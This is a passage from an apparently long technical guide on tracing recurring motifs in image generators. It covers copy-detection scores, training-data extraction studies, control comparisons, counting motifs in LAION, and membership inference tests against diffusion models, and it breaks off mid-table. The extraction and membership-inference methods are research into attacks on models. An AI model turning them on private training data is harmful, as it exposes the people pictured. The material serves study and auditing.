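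CSD has rougher cut-offs. In the 2024 style study, researchers inspected pictures in the styles of 96 artists and suggested that a score below 0.5 means an artist's style is absent and a score above 0.8 means it is present. Pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 made from prompts naming the illustrator Greg Rutkowski scored low, and the researchers later learned of a report that the training data for that version excluded his work. The cut-offs are still a hypothesis, and a high score can't identify a source picture because thousands of pictures can share a style.

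### When the motif is small

An embedding summarises a whole picture, so a small figure in a large scene has little influence on it. Suppose, as a simplification, that an embedding is the average of the picture's contents, weighted by area, and that the motif and its background point in directions at right angles. If the motif fills a tenth of the generated picture, the cosine similarity with a training picture that shows only the motif is

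$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.9^2}} \approx 0.11.$$

If the motif fills the training picture, cropping the generated picture to the motif raises their similarity to 1. But if the motif fills only a tenth of both pictures, against unrelated backgrounds, the similarity starts at about 0.01 and cropping the generated picture raises it only to 0.11. The investigator then has to crop the training pictures too, which means building a much larger index with several entries per picture.

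Real embeddings are more complex than simple averages, and some match fragments to their source much better than others. In one test, Somepalli and colleagues kept a square patch covering a fifth of a picture and had a diffusion model generate the rest. SSCD scored 96 at finding the original, compared with 9 for CLIP.

Comparing whole pictures also makes it hard to match a generated picture that combines parts of several training pictures. Suppose it combines a car from one training picture with a tree from another. If it lies at a distance of 0.1 from each, the two training pictures can be at most 0.2 apart, even though they have nothing in common. An embedding that keeps them far apart therefore can't place the generated picture close to both. Somepalli and colleagues avoid this by splitting each embedding into pieces that correspond to parts of the picture, comparing the matching pieces,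 and keeping the highest score. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (Chen, Vice and colleagues, 2026) combines evidence from small patches, overall meaning and texture in one copy detector.

Cropping can make a source harder to identify. A tight crop of a face, for example, leaves out the clothes and the room, whose accidental details often distinguish one source from the many others with similar faces. Any control pictures need to be cropped in the same way as the motif.

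### What the large searches found

In 2022, Somepalli and colleagues ran the first well-known search of this kind on Stable Diffusion. They took 9,000 random captions from a LAION subset of 12 million pictures, generated pictures from them with version 1.4, and looked for the nearest match to each in the same subset. About 170 of the generated pictures, or 1.88%, had an SSCD score above 0.5. None of these matched the picture whose caption had been used as the prompt. Many contained copied material, such as a background or a particular sofa. The sofa appeared in about a fifth of the pictures generated from prompts that included "Canvas Wall Art Print".

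The 1.88% is the share of generated pictures that scored above 0.5, though it is often taken as the rate at which Stable Diffusion copies. Not every picture above 0.5 is a copy. The search also covered only 12 million pictures, less than 0.6% of the training data, so the figure leaves out copies of the rest. For example, the model could reproduce Munch's *The Scream*, which was in the training data but not among the 12 million.

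Nasr and colleagues looked for much closer copies where they were most likely, among the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set. They generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. They found 94 copies with their distance measure, and checking by eye brought the total to 109. More than half were photographs of a recognisable person. Most of the originals had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, though this partly reflects the team's choice to search the most duplicated pictures. They also tried the 10,000 pictures least like the rest of the training set and found no copies.

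Copying on this scale is rare, but its rate depends on the model and on the size of the training set. The same method applied to 1,000 heavily duplicated pictures in the training set of Imagen, a Google model, found 23 copies. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on 50,000 small pictures copied none of them, while one trained for much longer on 1,000 pictures copied in over 90% of its output.

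*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes "template verbatims", generated pictures that reproduce most of a training picture but vary in some part. To identify one, a detector has to find the original and mask the part that varies. Webster extracted training pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4, and reports that template verbatims persist even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates. Template verbatims are probably the most relevant kind of copying for recurring motifs, since a fixed figure with changing surroundings could easily look like a character to viewers.

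Research from 2026 has mostly improved methods for detecting and preventing such copies, and there is less evidence on how often newer generators make them. *JaRS* (2026), a method for locating the copied region of a picture, relies on Webster's catalogue of 500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 219 for version 2.1. *Broken Memories* (2026) uses sets of the same size. *JaRS* also covers a diffusion transformer (a more recent type of network) and Realistic Vision, a model tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5. With Realistic Vision, 198 of the catalogued prompts produced no confirmed copy in four seeds. The tuning may have weakened some of the copies, or four seeds may be too few to find them.

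Published copying rates for newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are hard to find. One obstacle is that the developers have not published their full training sets. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier extraction studies relied on help such as training captions or a searchable training set, which outsiders lack for these newer models.

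There is some evidence that better models stay closer to their training pictures without copying them. *Beyond Sample Copying* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026) compared the half-finished output of models trained on ImageNet, a research collection, and on small pictures with both their training pictures and similar pictures they had never seen. Larger models and longer training brought the output closer to the training pictures relative to the unseen ones. These were not text-to-image models, so the result is only suggestive for generators like Midjourney. If it carries over, an investigator could expect motifs from newer models to have fairly close training neighbours even without copying.

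### Why a search needs a control

Almost any picture has a near neighbour among billions of others. If an unrelated training picture has a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring above 0.5 with a given motif, and the pictures are independent, a search of 12 million pictures has about a 1% chance of returning at least one score that high. For all of LAION-5B, the chance is over 99%. A score therefore means little without knowing what other pictures score in the same index.

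When Nasr and colleagues searched the training set of a small model for close matches, nearly all the supposed copies were plain blue skies or green landscapes. One generated sky was at a distance of 0.06 from its nearest training picture, but many other training pictures of skies were about as close. A real copy was slightly farther from its source, at 0.07, but almost every other training picture was more than 0.2 away. So they divided the distance to the nearest training picture by half the average distance to the 50 nearest, which makes a match stand out only if it is unusually close compared with the others. Gu and colleagues use a simpler rule and count a generated picture as copied if its nearest training picture is less than a third as far away as the next nearest.

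Both rules can fail on a training set with duplicates. If the source appears a hundred times, the nearest 50 pictures may all be copies of it, so the nearest is no closer than the rest. Since models copy duplicated pictures most, an investigator should merge duplicates before using either rule.

Controls avoid some of this trouble, and a good search has at least two sets of them. The first is unrelated pictures from the same generator, which show how close the model's output normally comes to its training data. The second is real photographs of the same sort of subject as the motif, taken from outside the training set, to show how close a picture of this subject comes when no model was involved. These photographs should not have been online when the developers collected the data, since any that were may be in the training set.

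Suppose an investigator generates 40 close-ups of a woman with red cheeks and records the highest SSCD score for each. The controls are 200 unrelated pictures from the same generator and 200 unpublished photographs of women's faces.

| Set | Median best score | Share scoring 0.42 or more | Share scoring 0.58 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 motif pictures | 0.42 | 50% | 2.5% (one picture) |
| 200 unrelated generated pictures | 0.31 | 5% | 0% |
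| 200 outside photographs of faces | 0.41 | 46% | 2% |

The motif is almost as close to the training data as the outside photographs are, so its closeness is what a large collection of faces produces. It scores closer than the unrelated generated pictures, but those were poor controls because they were mostly landscapes and cars.

Only 2% of the photographs score as high as the one picture at 0.58, but the investigator picked that picture as the best of 40. If each picture has a 2% chance of reaching 0.58, the chance that at least one of 40 does is $1 - 0.98^{40}$, or about 55%. A fair comparison would set its score against the best score in random groups of 40 photographs.

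If instead 30 of the 40 motif pictures scored above 0.75 with the same training picture, and no control scored that high with any training picture, that would be strong evidence of a near-copy. The investigator should still look at the matching pictures, in case they all follow a common template.

Pizzi and colleagues build a similar correction into the score itself by subtracting a multiple of the query's average similarity to its nearest neighbours in a separate background collection. In the example, if that average is 0.40 and the multiple is 1, a score of 0.42 falls to 0.02, while a near-copy's score falls from 0.81 to 0.41. They warn that the correction can hide content that resembles the background collection, so a collection that contains the motif would cancel the match the investigator is looking for.

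Even a match that passes these controls shows only that the two images are unusually similar. Other methods are needed to determine whether the training picture influenced the output.

### What an investigator can still search

Searching LAION was easiest between 2022 and the end of 2023. In August 2022, Andy Baio, a writer and technologist, and Simon Willison, a software developer, put online a tool for browsing 12 million of its pictures, the same subset that Somepalli's team used. Users could search the captions and see which websites the pictures came from.

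Clip-retrieval, an open-source program, could search by picture as well as by text. LAION's *CLIP-RETRIEVAL UPDATE* (2023) announced a new index for it that covered all of LAION-5B, including the data behind Stable Diffusion 2. Have I Been Trained, a site by the company Spawning, offered a similar search so that people could find their own work and opt out of future training. The Decoder reports that a woman named Lapine found a private medical photograph of herself in the dataset. Her name was not attached to the picture, so a search by name would have missed it.

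Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory then found 3,226 instances of suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B (404 Media, *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, 2023). LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, saying it wanted to make sure its datasets were safe before republishing them (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

Finding such material in the training data also meant that nobody could still rely on an earlier, reasonable guess about how some generators could produce such imagery. According to Fortune (2023), anti-abuse researchers had believed that these generators could do so only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from harmless photographs of children.

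The public search services were also disrupted. In January 2024, a user opened an issue in clip-retrieval's GitHub repository with a title beginning "laion5B is down". Spawning restored Have I Been Trained in February 2024, with safeguards to block abuse material. It is uncertain whether any of these services still offers a working search of LAION in late 2026, so planning an investigation around them is risky.

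LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It is the obvious place to start, but it isn't exactly what Stable Diffusion was trained on. Aubin and colleagues lost 1.29 million of their LAION pictures when they kept only those that were also in the safe edition of Re-LAION-5B's English part. This hardly matters for most motifs, but the missing pictures could be the relevant ones if the motif is gory or sexual.

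Dead links in LAION's list are a wider problem. Somepalli's team had to discard pictures with dead links when they built their style dataset in 2024, and more links will have failed since. Vespa's *Billion Scale Image Search* notes that LAION-5B also includes CLIP embeddings, so anyone with those files can still use them to find the entry for a vanished picture. But without a saved copy, nobody can inspect the picture or compute its SSCD embedding. An investigator should report how many of the nearest entries no longer load, since any of them could be the source.

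In late 2026, therefore, people who want to search LAION mostly have to run the search themselves. ClickHouse publishes instructions for searching 100 million LAION embeddings, and Vespa publishes instructions for a billion-scale search. A university group or a determined hobbyist with a good server could do this, provided they can get the data files.

MONET, which Aubin and colleagues published in 2026, is now the easiest large set to search. It contains 103.8 million pictures, of which 46.3 million come from LAION. It comes with search indexes for CLIP, DINOv2 (a later version of DINO) and SSCD, so an investigator can compare all three kinds of similarity without computing embeddings of the training pictures. It also records the locations of faces, which helps with cropping. MONET leaves out small pictures, pictures from stock-photo sites and pictures with low aesthetic scores, so it is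 a poor substitute for the full LAION-5B when the motif comes from Stable Diffusion.

For most generators, the obstacle is that the training set isn't public at all:

- Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 learned from known parts of LAION-5B. Stability AI told Bloomberg that version 2.0 used a subset with less unsafe content.
- DALL-E mini's developers listed their sources, which are much smaller.
- CommonCanvas learned from Creative Commons pictures, which its developers collected in a public catalogue.
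- Aubin and colleagues trained a model only on MONET. An outsider would need its weights as well as the dataset to trace a motif from start to finish.
- Midjourney learned partly from LAION-5B, according to Knowing Machines, the research project that published *Models All The Way Down*. The rest of its data is secret, so a search can find a source but can't rule one out.
- Google has not published Imagen's training set, nor OpenAI that of DALL-E 2. For Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, a search of LAION can at best show that a similar picture was available on the web.

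Even a fully public training set may not show where a motif first came from. About 13% of the pictures in MONET were generated by other models, namely two versions of FLUX and Z-Image. If a motif's nearest neighbours are among these pictures, the new model may have learned it from an older one whose training data nobody outside the company can search. MONET labels its generated pictures, so an investigator can at least tell when a neighbour is one of them.

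## Counting how common a motif is

The claim that a motif comes from "common training imagery" is about frequency, so one look-alike can't support it. If a search finds a photograph of an older woman with red cheeks, the training set contains at least one such picture. It might contain fifty or ten million, and the top fifty results could look much the same either way. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to count the motif in both the training set and the generator's output.

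### Defining the motif and comparing shares

A count needs a definition that two people can apply separately with much the same results. "Creepy woman" won't do. "A woman who looks over 50, with red patches on both cheeks, whose face fills at least a quarter of the picture" is better. Two coders then label the same pictures without conferring. Since they would sometimes agree by luck, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

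$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they agree on 180 of 200 pictures, and each finds the motif in 50 of them. Chance agreement is $0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 0.625$, so kappa is $(0.9 - 0.625)/0.375 \approx 0.73$. That is usable but not great, so it would help to discuss the disagreements, tighten the definition and try it on new pictures.

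Researchers should settle the definition before counting in the training set, because every added detail makes the motif rarer. Someone who believes in a hidden persona can get a low count by requiring the dim room and the anguished look, and a sceptic can get a high one by dropping the red cheeks. Reporting counts for both a broad and a narrow definition makes it harder to skew the result this way, whether deliberately or by accident.

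For the training side, the investigator collects captions that resemble the prompt and has the coders label a random sample of their pictures. For the output side, the investigator generates a few hundred pictures with different seeds and keeps them all. The amplification ratio compares the two shares:

$$R = \frac{\text{share of generated pictures that show the motif}}{\text{share of matched training pictures that show it}}$$

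A ratio near 1 means that the generator shows the motif about as often as its training pictures do.

Watches are a good example, because advertisements usually show them at about ten past ten. A viewer who keeps getting that time from a generator might suspect that it is a message. The numbers below are invented and cover only pictures in which the watch hands are readable.

| Set | Pictures | Showing 10:05 to 10:15 | Share | Ratio |
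|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from "a photo of a wristwatch" | 400 | 328 | 82% | |
| Training pictures with "watch" anywhere in the caption | 600 | 300 | 50% | 1.64 |
| Training pictures whose captions are closest to the prompt | 500 | 400 | 80% | 1.03 |

Hands set at random would fall in that range about 1.4% of the time, so the pattern is real. The generator produces it about as often as it appears in the product photographs that the prompt resembles. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of those two rates runs from about 0.96 to 1.09. The generator seems to exaggerate the pattern when compared with all the watch pictures, but many of those are snapshots of people wearing watches, which show whatever time it happened to be.

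The ratio becomes unreliable when the motif is rare. If a sample of 1,000 matched pictures contains none, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%. If the training set has a million matching captions, that share would be about 3,000 pictures.

Some prompts also have no obvious set of matching captions. The blank prompts that produced women in saris can be compared with training images whose captions are short or missing. No group of captions matches a negative prompt such as "Brando::-1", so the best available comparison is the motif's share of the whole training set. A high ratio is then hard to interpret, because the prompt may simply have pushed the generator towards an unusual part of the data.

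### When captions and prompts don't match

The difference between the two watch ratios is hypothetical, but the same problem has affected real studies. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined how Stable Diffusion depicts 62 occupations. For each occupation, they generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation. A program classified the faces as male or female.

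Women made up 10% of the engineers in the generated pictures and 10% of those in the training pictures whose captions had no gender words, so the amplification ratio for women was 1. Across all the training pictures, women made up 25% of the engineers. That gives a ratio of 0.4, which makes the model appear to have made the skew much worse, but many of the captions mentioned gender and the prompts did not.

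People tend to mention gender when it goes against expectations. Captions stated the gender for 68% of the training pictures of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics. A search for every caption containing "mechanic" therefore returns many pictures whose captions specify gender, unlike a plain request for a mechanic.

The same engineers give a ratio of 0.4 for women and 1.2 for men, which is awkward if the two numbers are meant to describe one effect. Seshadri and her co-authors use a difference instead. With $G$ as the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ as the percentage in the training pictures, they compute

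$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|.$$

For engineers, this measure is $40 - 25 = 15$ percentage points with all captions and zero with the matched ones. It works for a two-way split, where 50% is a natural reference point. Most motifs have no such point, so the ratio suits them better.

Averaged over occupations and prompts, the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 shrank as the comparison improved:

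| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only those without gender words | 8.66 |
| The 500 captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Captions themselves used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates the model's amplification, because many of those captions state the person's gender and the model followed them 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, the average amplification was 2.05 points. Some amplification seems real, though far less than the first comparison suggested.

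Small changes in a prompt's wording also changed the results. "A portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" gave mostly women. An investigator who tests a motif with only one prompt may be measuring the effect of a word like "portrait".

But matching can go too far if investigators choose the training pictures by looking at them. By keeping the group with the most ten-past-ten watches, they can bring nearly any ratio down to 1. Seshadri and colleagues avoided this by choosing captions based only on their text, and investigators should do the same before anyone looks at the pictures.

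### How many pictures a model needs

A count is more useful if one knows how many pictures a model needs to learn a concept. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It counts how often each of 4,029 concepts, from goldfish to brushing teeth, appears in five training sets and compares the counts with the performance of 34 models, 24 of them image generators.

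They counted each concept in two ways. For captions, they built an index of which captions contain each word. For pictures, they used a tagging program called RAM++, which checks each picture against a list of described concepts. They then kept only the pairs in which both the caption and the picture matched the concept, because captions and pictures often don't match each other. The caption and picture had none of the concepts in common in 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller LAION set, and in 36% of the pairs in a collection of Flickr pictures.

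Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count, so if going from 100 pictures to 1,000 improves a score by 5 points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 improves it by about another 5. The pattern held for recognition models even after the team removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the tests. More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets. When the team asked three versions of Stable Diffusion for some of the rarest concepts, the models often drew the wrong thing, and they failed to draw an ocarina, for example.

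For image generators, the scores measure how attractive the pictures are and how well they fit a prompt that names the concept. They don't measure how often the concept appears when the prompt doesn't mention it, which is usually what people find strange about a motif. The study therefore supports the modest inference that if a model draws a figure well, its training data probably included many pictures of the figure or its parts.

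The study also found that counts of the same concepts in different datasets were strongly correlated, with coefficients between 0.63 and 0.97, although the datasets differed greatly in size and method of collection. A count in a public dataset is therefore a reasonable first estimate of how common a motif is in a secret training set, such as Midjourney's. The estimate is less reliable for a narrow motif, such as red triangles on cheeks, because the correlations are for everyday concepts.

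In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) looked for what they call the imitation threshold, the smallest number of training pictures of a person or an artist's style that lets a model produce a recognisable imitation on request. Because training a new model for each possible number would cost far too much, they compared people and artists who already appeared in the training data at different frequencies.

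The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect 400 names of one kind, such as celebrities, ranging from people who never appear in the captions to very famous ones.
2. Estimate how many training pictures really show each person. A caption search finds the name, and a face-recognition program checks the pictures. On average, only 60% of the pictures whose captions gave a name showed the person or style in question.
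3. Generate 1,000 pictures per name and score how closely they resemble the training pictures.
4. Sort the names by count and have an algorithm find the point at which the scores jump.

The final version of *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025) puts the threshold at roughly 200 to 700 pictures across four models. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it was 371 for celebrities, 302 for both politicians and classical artists, and 212 for modern artists. The researchers also trained models on new people or styles, using numbers of pictures above and below the threshold, and report that the results differed from their estimates by no more than about 10%.

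The method can support a threshold of about "a few hundred", but not a much more precise figure. For classical artists in Stable Diffusion 1.1, the threshold was 112 in the 2024 version and 304 in the 2025 one. Part of the difference may come from a change in the score, which now compares generated pictures with only the ten most similar training pictures instead of all of them. For celebrities in the same model, the 2025 version gives 399 with a standard error of 3, but also 399 ± 85. The 3 appears to describe the uncertainty in the average of 1,000 repeated estimates, and the 85 how much a single estimate varies.

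The exceptions show how counts can mislead. Stable Diffusion imitated the actress Thandiwe Newton well, although the team had found only 172 pictures of her. She also appears as "Thandie Newton", and searching for that spelling added 12,177 more. The model imitated Cacee Cobb poorly, although she was in 706 pictures, but she was alone in only six. A motif without a name is even harder to count, because investigators have to search by image, using tools that find look-alikes.

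Stable Diffusion 1.5 learned from the 2.3 billion English image-text pairs in LAION-5B, so 371 pictures are about one in six million of the total. A model can therefore learn to draw a face that is rare in its training data. The 3,000 pictures that a sample of 1,000 could miss would be more than enough for a model to learn one.

A model can memorise a single picture that has only about a hundred near-duplicates, even though *How Many Images Does It Take?* suggests that a model can't reproduce a concept whose count is below the threshold. Being able to draw a figure on request also doesn't explain why a model draws it unasked. If a face passes the threshold and appears in a fifth of the outputs for an unrelated prompt, the investigator still has to look at the prompt, the guidance weight and the post-training.

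### Loops that settle on lighthouses

When a motif appears only after a process has run many times, it is easy to overrate frequency in the training data as an explanation. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025), Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture, LLaVA described it, and Stable Diffusion XL drew a new picture from the description. The team ran 700 of these loops for 100 rounds each, with varied starting prompts and seven settings for the amount of randomness.

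The loops all drifted towards generic pictures, and 12 motifs dominated, including stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*, the same thing happened with four different generators and four different describers. In longer runs of up to 1,000 rounds, a loop sometimes stayed on one motif for hundreds of rounds before switching to another.

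Hintze told Scimex that he thinks the cause is largely a bias in the dataset, since the models learned from the kinds of things that people photograph. That is plausible, but convergence alone doesn't prove it. Images can also converge on a motif because it is easy to preserve when a picture is turned into words and back. The phrase "a lighthouse in a storm" describes that kind of picture quite fully, while a description of an odd gesture or an unusual pattern leaves out most of what made the picture distinctive.

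A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a loop can show only two motifs, which are equally common in the training set. In each round it leaves motif A with probability $a$ and motif B with probability $b$. In the long run, the share of rounds spent on A is

$$\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If the loop has a 1% chance of leaving A in each round and a 10% chance of leaving B, it spends about 91% of its rounds on A. Someone who looked only at the final pictures would conclude that A was ten times as common in the training data.

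One could test how much of the convergence comes from frequency by counting the 12 motifs in a large captioned dataset and comparing them with equally common motifs on which no loop settled. If lighthouses are no more frequent than crowded buses, something other than frequency must explain why loops settle on lighthouses and not on buses. One could also start a loop from an image of a crowded bus and count how many rounds the bus keeps appearing.

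Max Read attributes Loab's persistence to a similar process, in which Swanson kept feeding images of her back into the model. A face is more likely than most background details to survive each round, regardless of how many similar faces are in the training set.

### A critic's way of reading the pictures

People outside machine learning also use a less formal version of this comparison. In *How to Read an AI Image*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio treats a generated picture as evidence about a dataset. He notes patterns across many outputs from a prompt, then looks for those patterns in the training data. Starting with many pictures makes a viewer less likely to build a theory on the most striking one.

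It also takes few resources and is good at finding things to count, since a careful viewer will notice regularities that no tagging program has on its list. But critics who look up only the patterns that interest them will usually find some training pictures that fit. They could test their reading by counting the same pattern under a few comparison captions. For instance, someone who thinks that a generator makes brides look sad because its wedding pictures do could compare how often sad faces appear in training pictures of brides and of bridesmaids.

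In *An Incredibly Average Face*, the artist Hartmann shows how much a close look at outputs alone can reveal. She generated 31,200 portraits by combining words for beauty, subject and style with 40 seeds. Portraits from the same seed had similar compositions, and portraits in the same style had similar colours. In every style, the difference between "beautiful" and "ugly" depended heavily on how young the skin looked.

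Similarities between images made from the same seed can mislead anyone who then searches the dataset. A critic who used one seed for a whole series might notice that all the faces tilt the same way and search the training pictures for tilted faces, even though the tilt came from the starting noise. The link between beauty and young skin is a better candidate because it recurred in every style, but Hartmann didn't look it up in a dataset. A count could compare how often young skin appears under captions with "beautiful" and under those with "ugly".

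### Why the raw dataset is the wrong denominator

Even a careful count can cover the wrong images, because developers change a dataset before and during training. OpenAI describes three such changes in its account of preparing the data for DALL-E 2.

OpenAI first filtered out violent and sexual pictures, with filters set to remove too much rather than too little. The filters discarded about 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless. To test the effect, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the full data produced more men than women, and the version trained on the filtered data produced almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more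 often than men, and that the filters might also be biased.

An outsider who counted chief executives in the unfiltered data would have found a high amplification ratio and attributed it to the model, even though much of the change would have come from the filter. This example is stronger evidence than most in this area because OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their data.

OpenAI then gave the remaining pictures different weights in training. If a filter removes 50 of 100 cat pictures and 75 of 100 dog pictures, counting each remaining dog picture twice restores the balance. To do this without listing every category, the company trained a small classifier to predict whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered set, and used the ratio of the two probabilities as the weight. A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of $0.8/0.2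 = 4$. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values.

With weights, the relevant quantity is the effective share:

$$\text{effective share} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if picture $i$ shows the motif and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the picture's weight in training, which is 0 if the developers removed the picture. Reweighting can't restore a motif if the filter removed every picture of it. This could matter for gory figures, because a violence filter targets the kind of picture they come from.

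The last change was deduplication, the removal of near-copies. It cut almost a quarter of the dataset because OpenAI's program counted pictures as near-copies even when they differed in meaningful ways. The program kept only one picture from each group of near-copies, and one group showed the same clock at different hours.

Deduplication could easily change the result for the watches. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 400 matched pictures showing ten past ten include many near-copies from online shops, and that removing these leaves 150, while the 100 pictures showing other times are all different. The training share falls from 80% to 60%, and the amplification ratio rises from 1.03 to 1.37, even though the generator and its output haven't changed.

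For Stable Diffusion, the main complication is that different stages of training used different subsets. Buschek and Thorp point out that LAION-5B comes in three parts: English captions, captions in other languages, and captions whose language the software couldn't identify. The software often sorted captions wrongly. It labelled 34 million as Luxembourgish, but a look at these shows that most are in English or some other language. Someone counting a motif for version 1.5, which was trained on the English part, should leave out pictures that were sorted into the other parts, even if their captions are in English.

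Version 1.5 was also trained for longer than version 1.4 on pictures that LAION's aesthetics program had scored highly. The extra training made little difference in the occupation study, where the first comparison gave 12.07 points of amplification for version 1.5 and 12.57 for version 1.4. It might have a stronger effect on a motif that depends on what people find attractive, so it makes sense to count such a motif in the high-scoring subset as well as in the full English part.

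When developers don't disclose these steps, an investigator can calculate the ratio under several assumptions, for instance with and without duplicates. If a motif is 50 times as common in the outputs as in the matched training pictures, and 40 times as common once duplicates are removed, the uncertainty hardly matters because both ratios are far above 1. But if the ratio moves between 0.8 and 1.5, the investigator can't tell from the count whether the generator amplifies the motif.

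## Testing whether the model saw a particular image

Membership inference means testing a model's behaviour to guess whether a particular picture was in its training set. Suppose someone finds an old photograph that looks just like a figure Midjourney keeps producing. They can't look it up in Midjourney's training set, which is secret. They can only feed the photograph to the model, or prompt for something like it, and see how the model behaves. These tests can't find a candidate picture, so the investigator has to supply one.

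### The basic test

Training reduces a diffusion model's error at guessing the noise in its training pictures. The model should therefore make slightly smaller errors on those pictures than on similar ones that it never trained on. The simplest test measures this:

1. Add random noise to the candidate picture, as in training.
2. Have the model guess the noise, using the picture's caption or a machine-written substitute.
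3. Compute the squared error of the guess.
4. Repeat with fresh noise at several noise levels, and average the errors.
5. If the average is below a threshold, flag the picture as a member of the training set.

The investigator sets the threshold using pictures known to be in or out of the training data. This is hard because some pictures are easier for the model than others. If a plain sky gives an error of 0.05 and a crowd gives 0.20, and training on a picture lowers its error by 0.002, the threshold mostly separates skies from crowds.

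Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen member of the training set higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect test gives 100%. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue that such averages are a poor guide to whether a test can identify any member with confidence. They recommend reporting the share of members a test catches when its false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags) is fixed at a very low level, such as 0.1%. Most of the earlier tests they examined did poorly by this standard.

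### Better comparisons

Most refinements try to remove the part of the error that doesn't depend on whether the picture was in the training data. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (Liang and You, 2024) describes several. PIA replaces the random noise with noise the model predicts. SecMI moves a noisy picture one step forward and one step back, then measures how far the result is from the noisy picture it started with. PFAMI compares a picture's error with the errors on cropped versions of it, on the theory that a training picture should have a noticeably lower error than its crops.

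GSA uses gradients, the changes to the weights that training would make to reduce the error on a picture. The gradients should look different if the model has trained on the picture. GSA measures their size in different parts of the network and trains a classifier to tell pictures that were in the training data from pictures that weren't. It needs the model's weights, so it can't be used on most commercial generators.

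Another test, CLiD, compares how well the model fits a picture with and without its caption. A model may learn the pairing of a picture and its caption more closely than the picture alone, so the caption should improve the fit more for a picture in the training data. Because both measurements use the same picture, the comparison also cancels some of the effect of how easy or hard that picture is to fit.

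Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Structural Memorization*, look at a picture's layout instead of the noise. They use the model's own noise predictions to corrupt the picture slightly, decode the result, and score how much of the original structure remains. Training pictures kept more of their structure than other pictures, with the largest difference at around step 100 of 1,000. On Stable Diffusion 1.1, the AUC was 92%, compared with 77% for the basic test.

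The test in *Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) relies on a flaw in how the models add noise. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, the noisiest training pictures still contain the original at almost 7% of its strength, about ten times as much as on the schedule of Ho, Jain and Abbeel. Lian and colleagues argue that models learn to use this trace. They use a public model to convert a candidate picture into starting noise, give that noise and the caption to the model under test, and measure how closely the output resembles the candidate. The AUC was 90% on one set of photographs but fell to 64% with machine-written captions.

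In that study, the members were pictures used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 after its original training, and the largest collection had 2,500 of them. The test could be useful if a motif appears only in a fine-tuned version of a public model, but the result provides little information about the hundreds of millions of pictures used in the original training.

### What inflated the scores

One flaw Liang and You identify in the earlier evaluations is that many used small models that had made hundreds or even thousands of passes over at most 50,000 pictures. They say Stable Diffusion 1.5 made only one pass over about 600 million pictures, so its error on any one of them is barely lower than on a picture it never trained on.

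Other evaluations did use Stable Diffusion, but took the members from LAION and the non-members from MS-COCO, a research collection of everyday photographs. A test can then score well by detecting which collection a picture came from. To show how easy this is, Liang and You trained an ordinary image classifier on the two collections without access to the generator. On pictures it had not been trained on, this "blind" classifier flagged 90% of the LAION pictures and 12% of the MS-COCO pictures as members.

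They then repeated the tests with non-members that also came from LAION. In each run, they used 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members to set the threshold or train the classifier, then checked it on the same number of new pictures, a step earlier studies had often skipped. The table gives the results on the new pictures, with the three error-based tests set to a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Test | MS-COCO non-members: members flagged | MS-COCO non-members: non-members flagged | LAION non-members: members flagged | LAION non-members: non-members flagged |
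|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecMI | 31.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| PIA | 34.2% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
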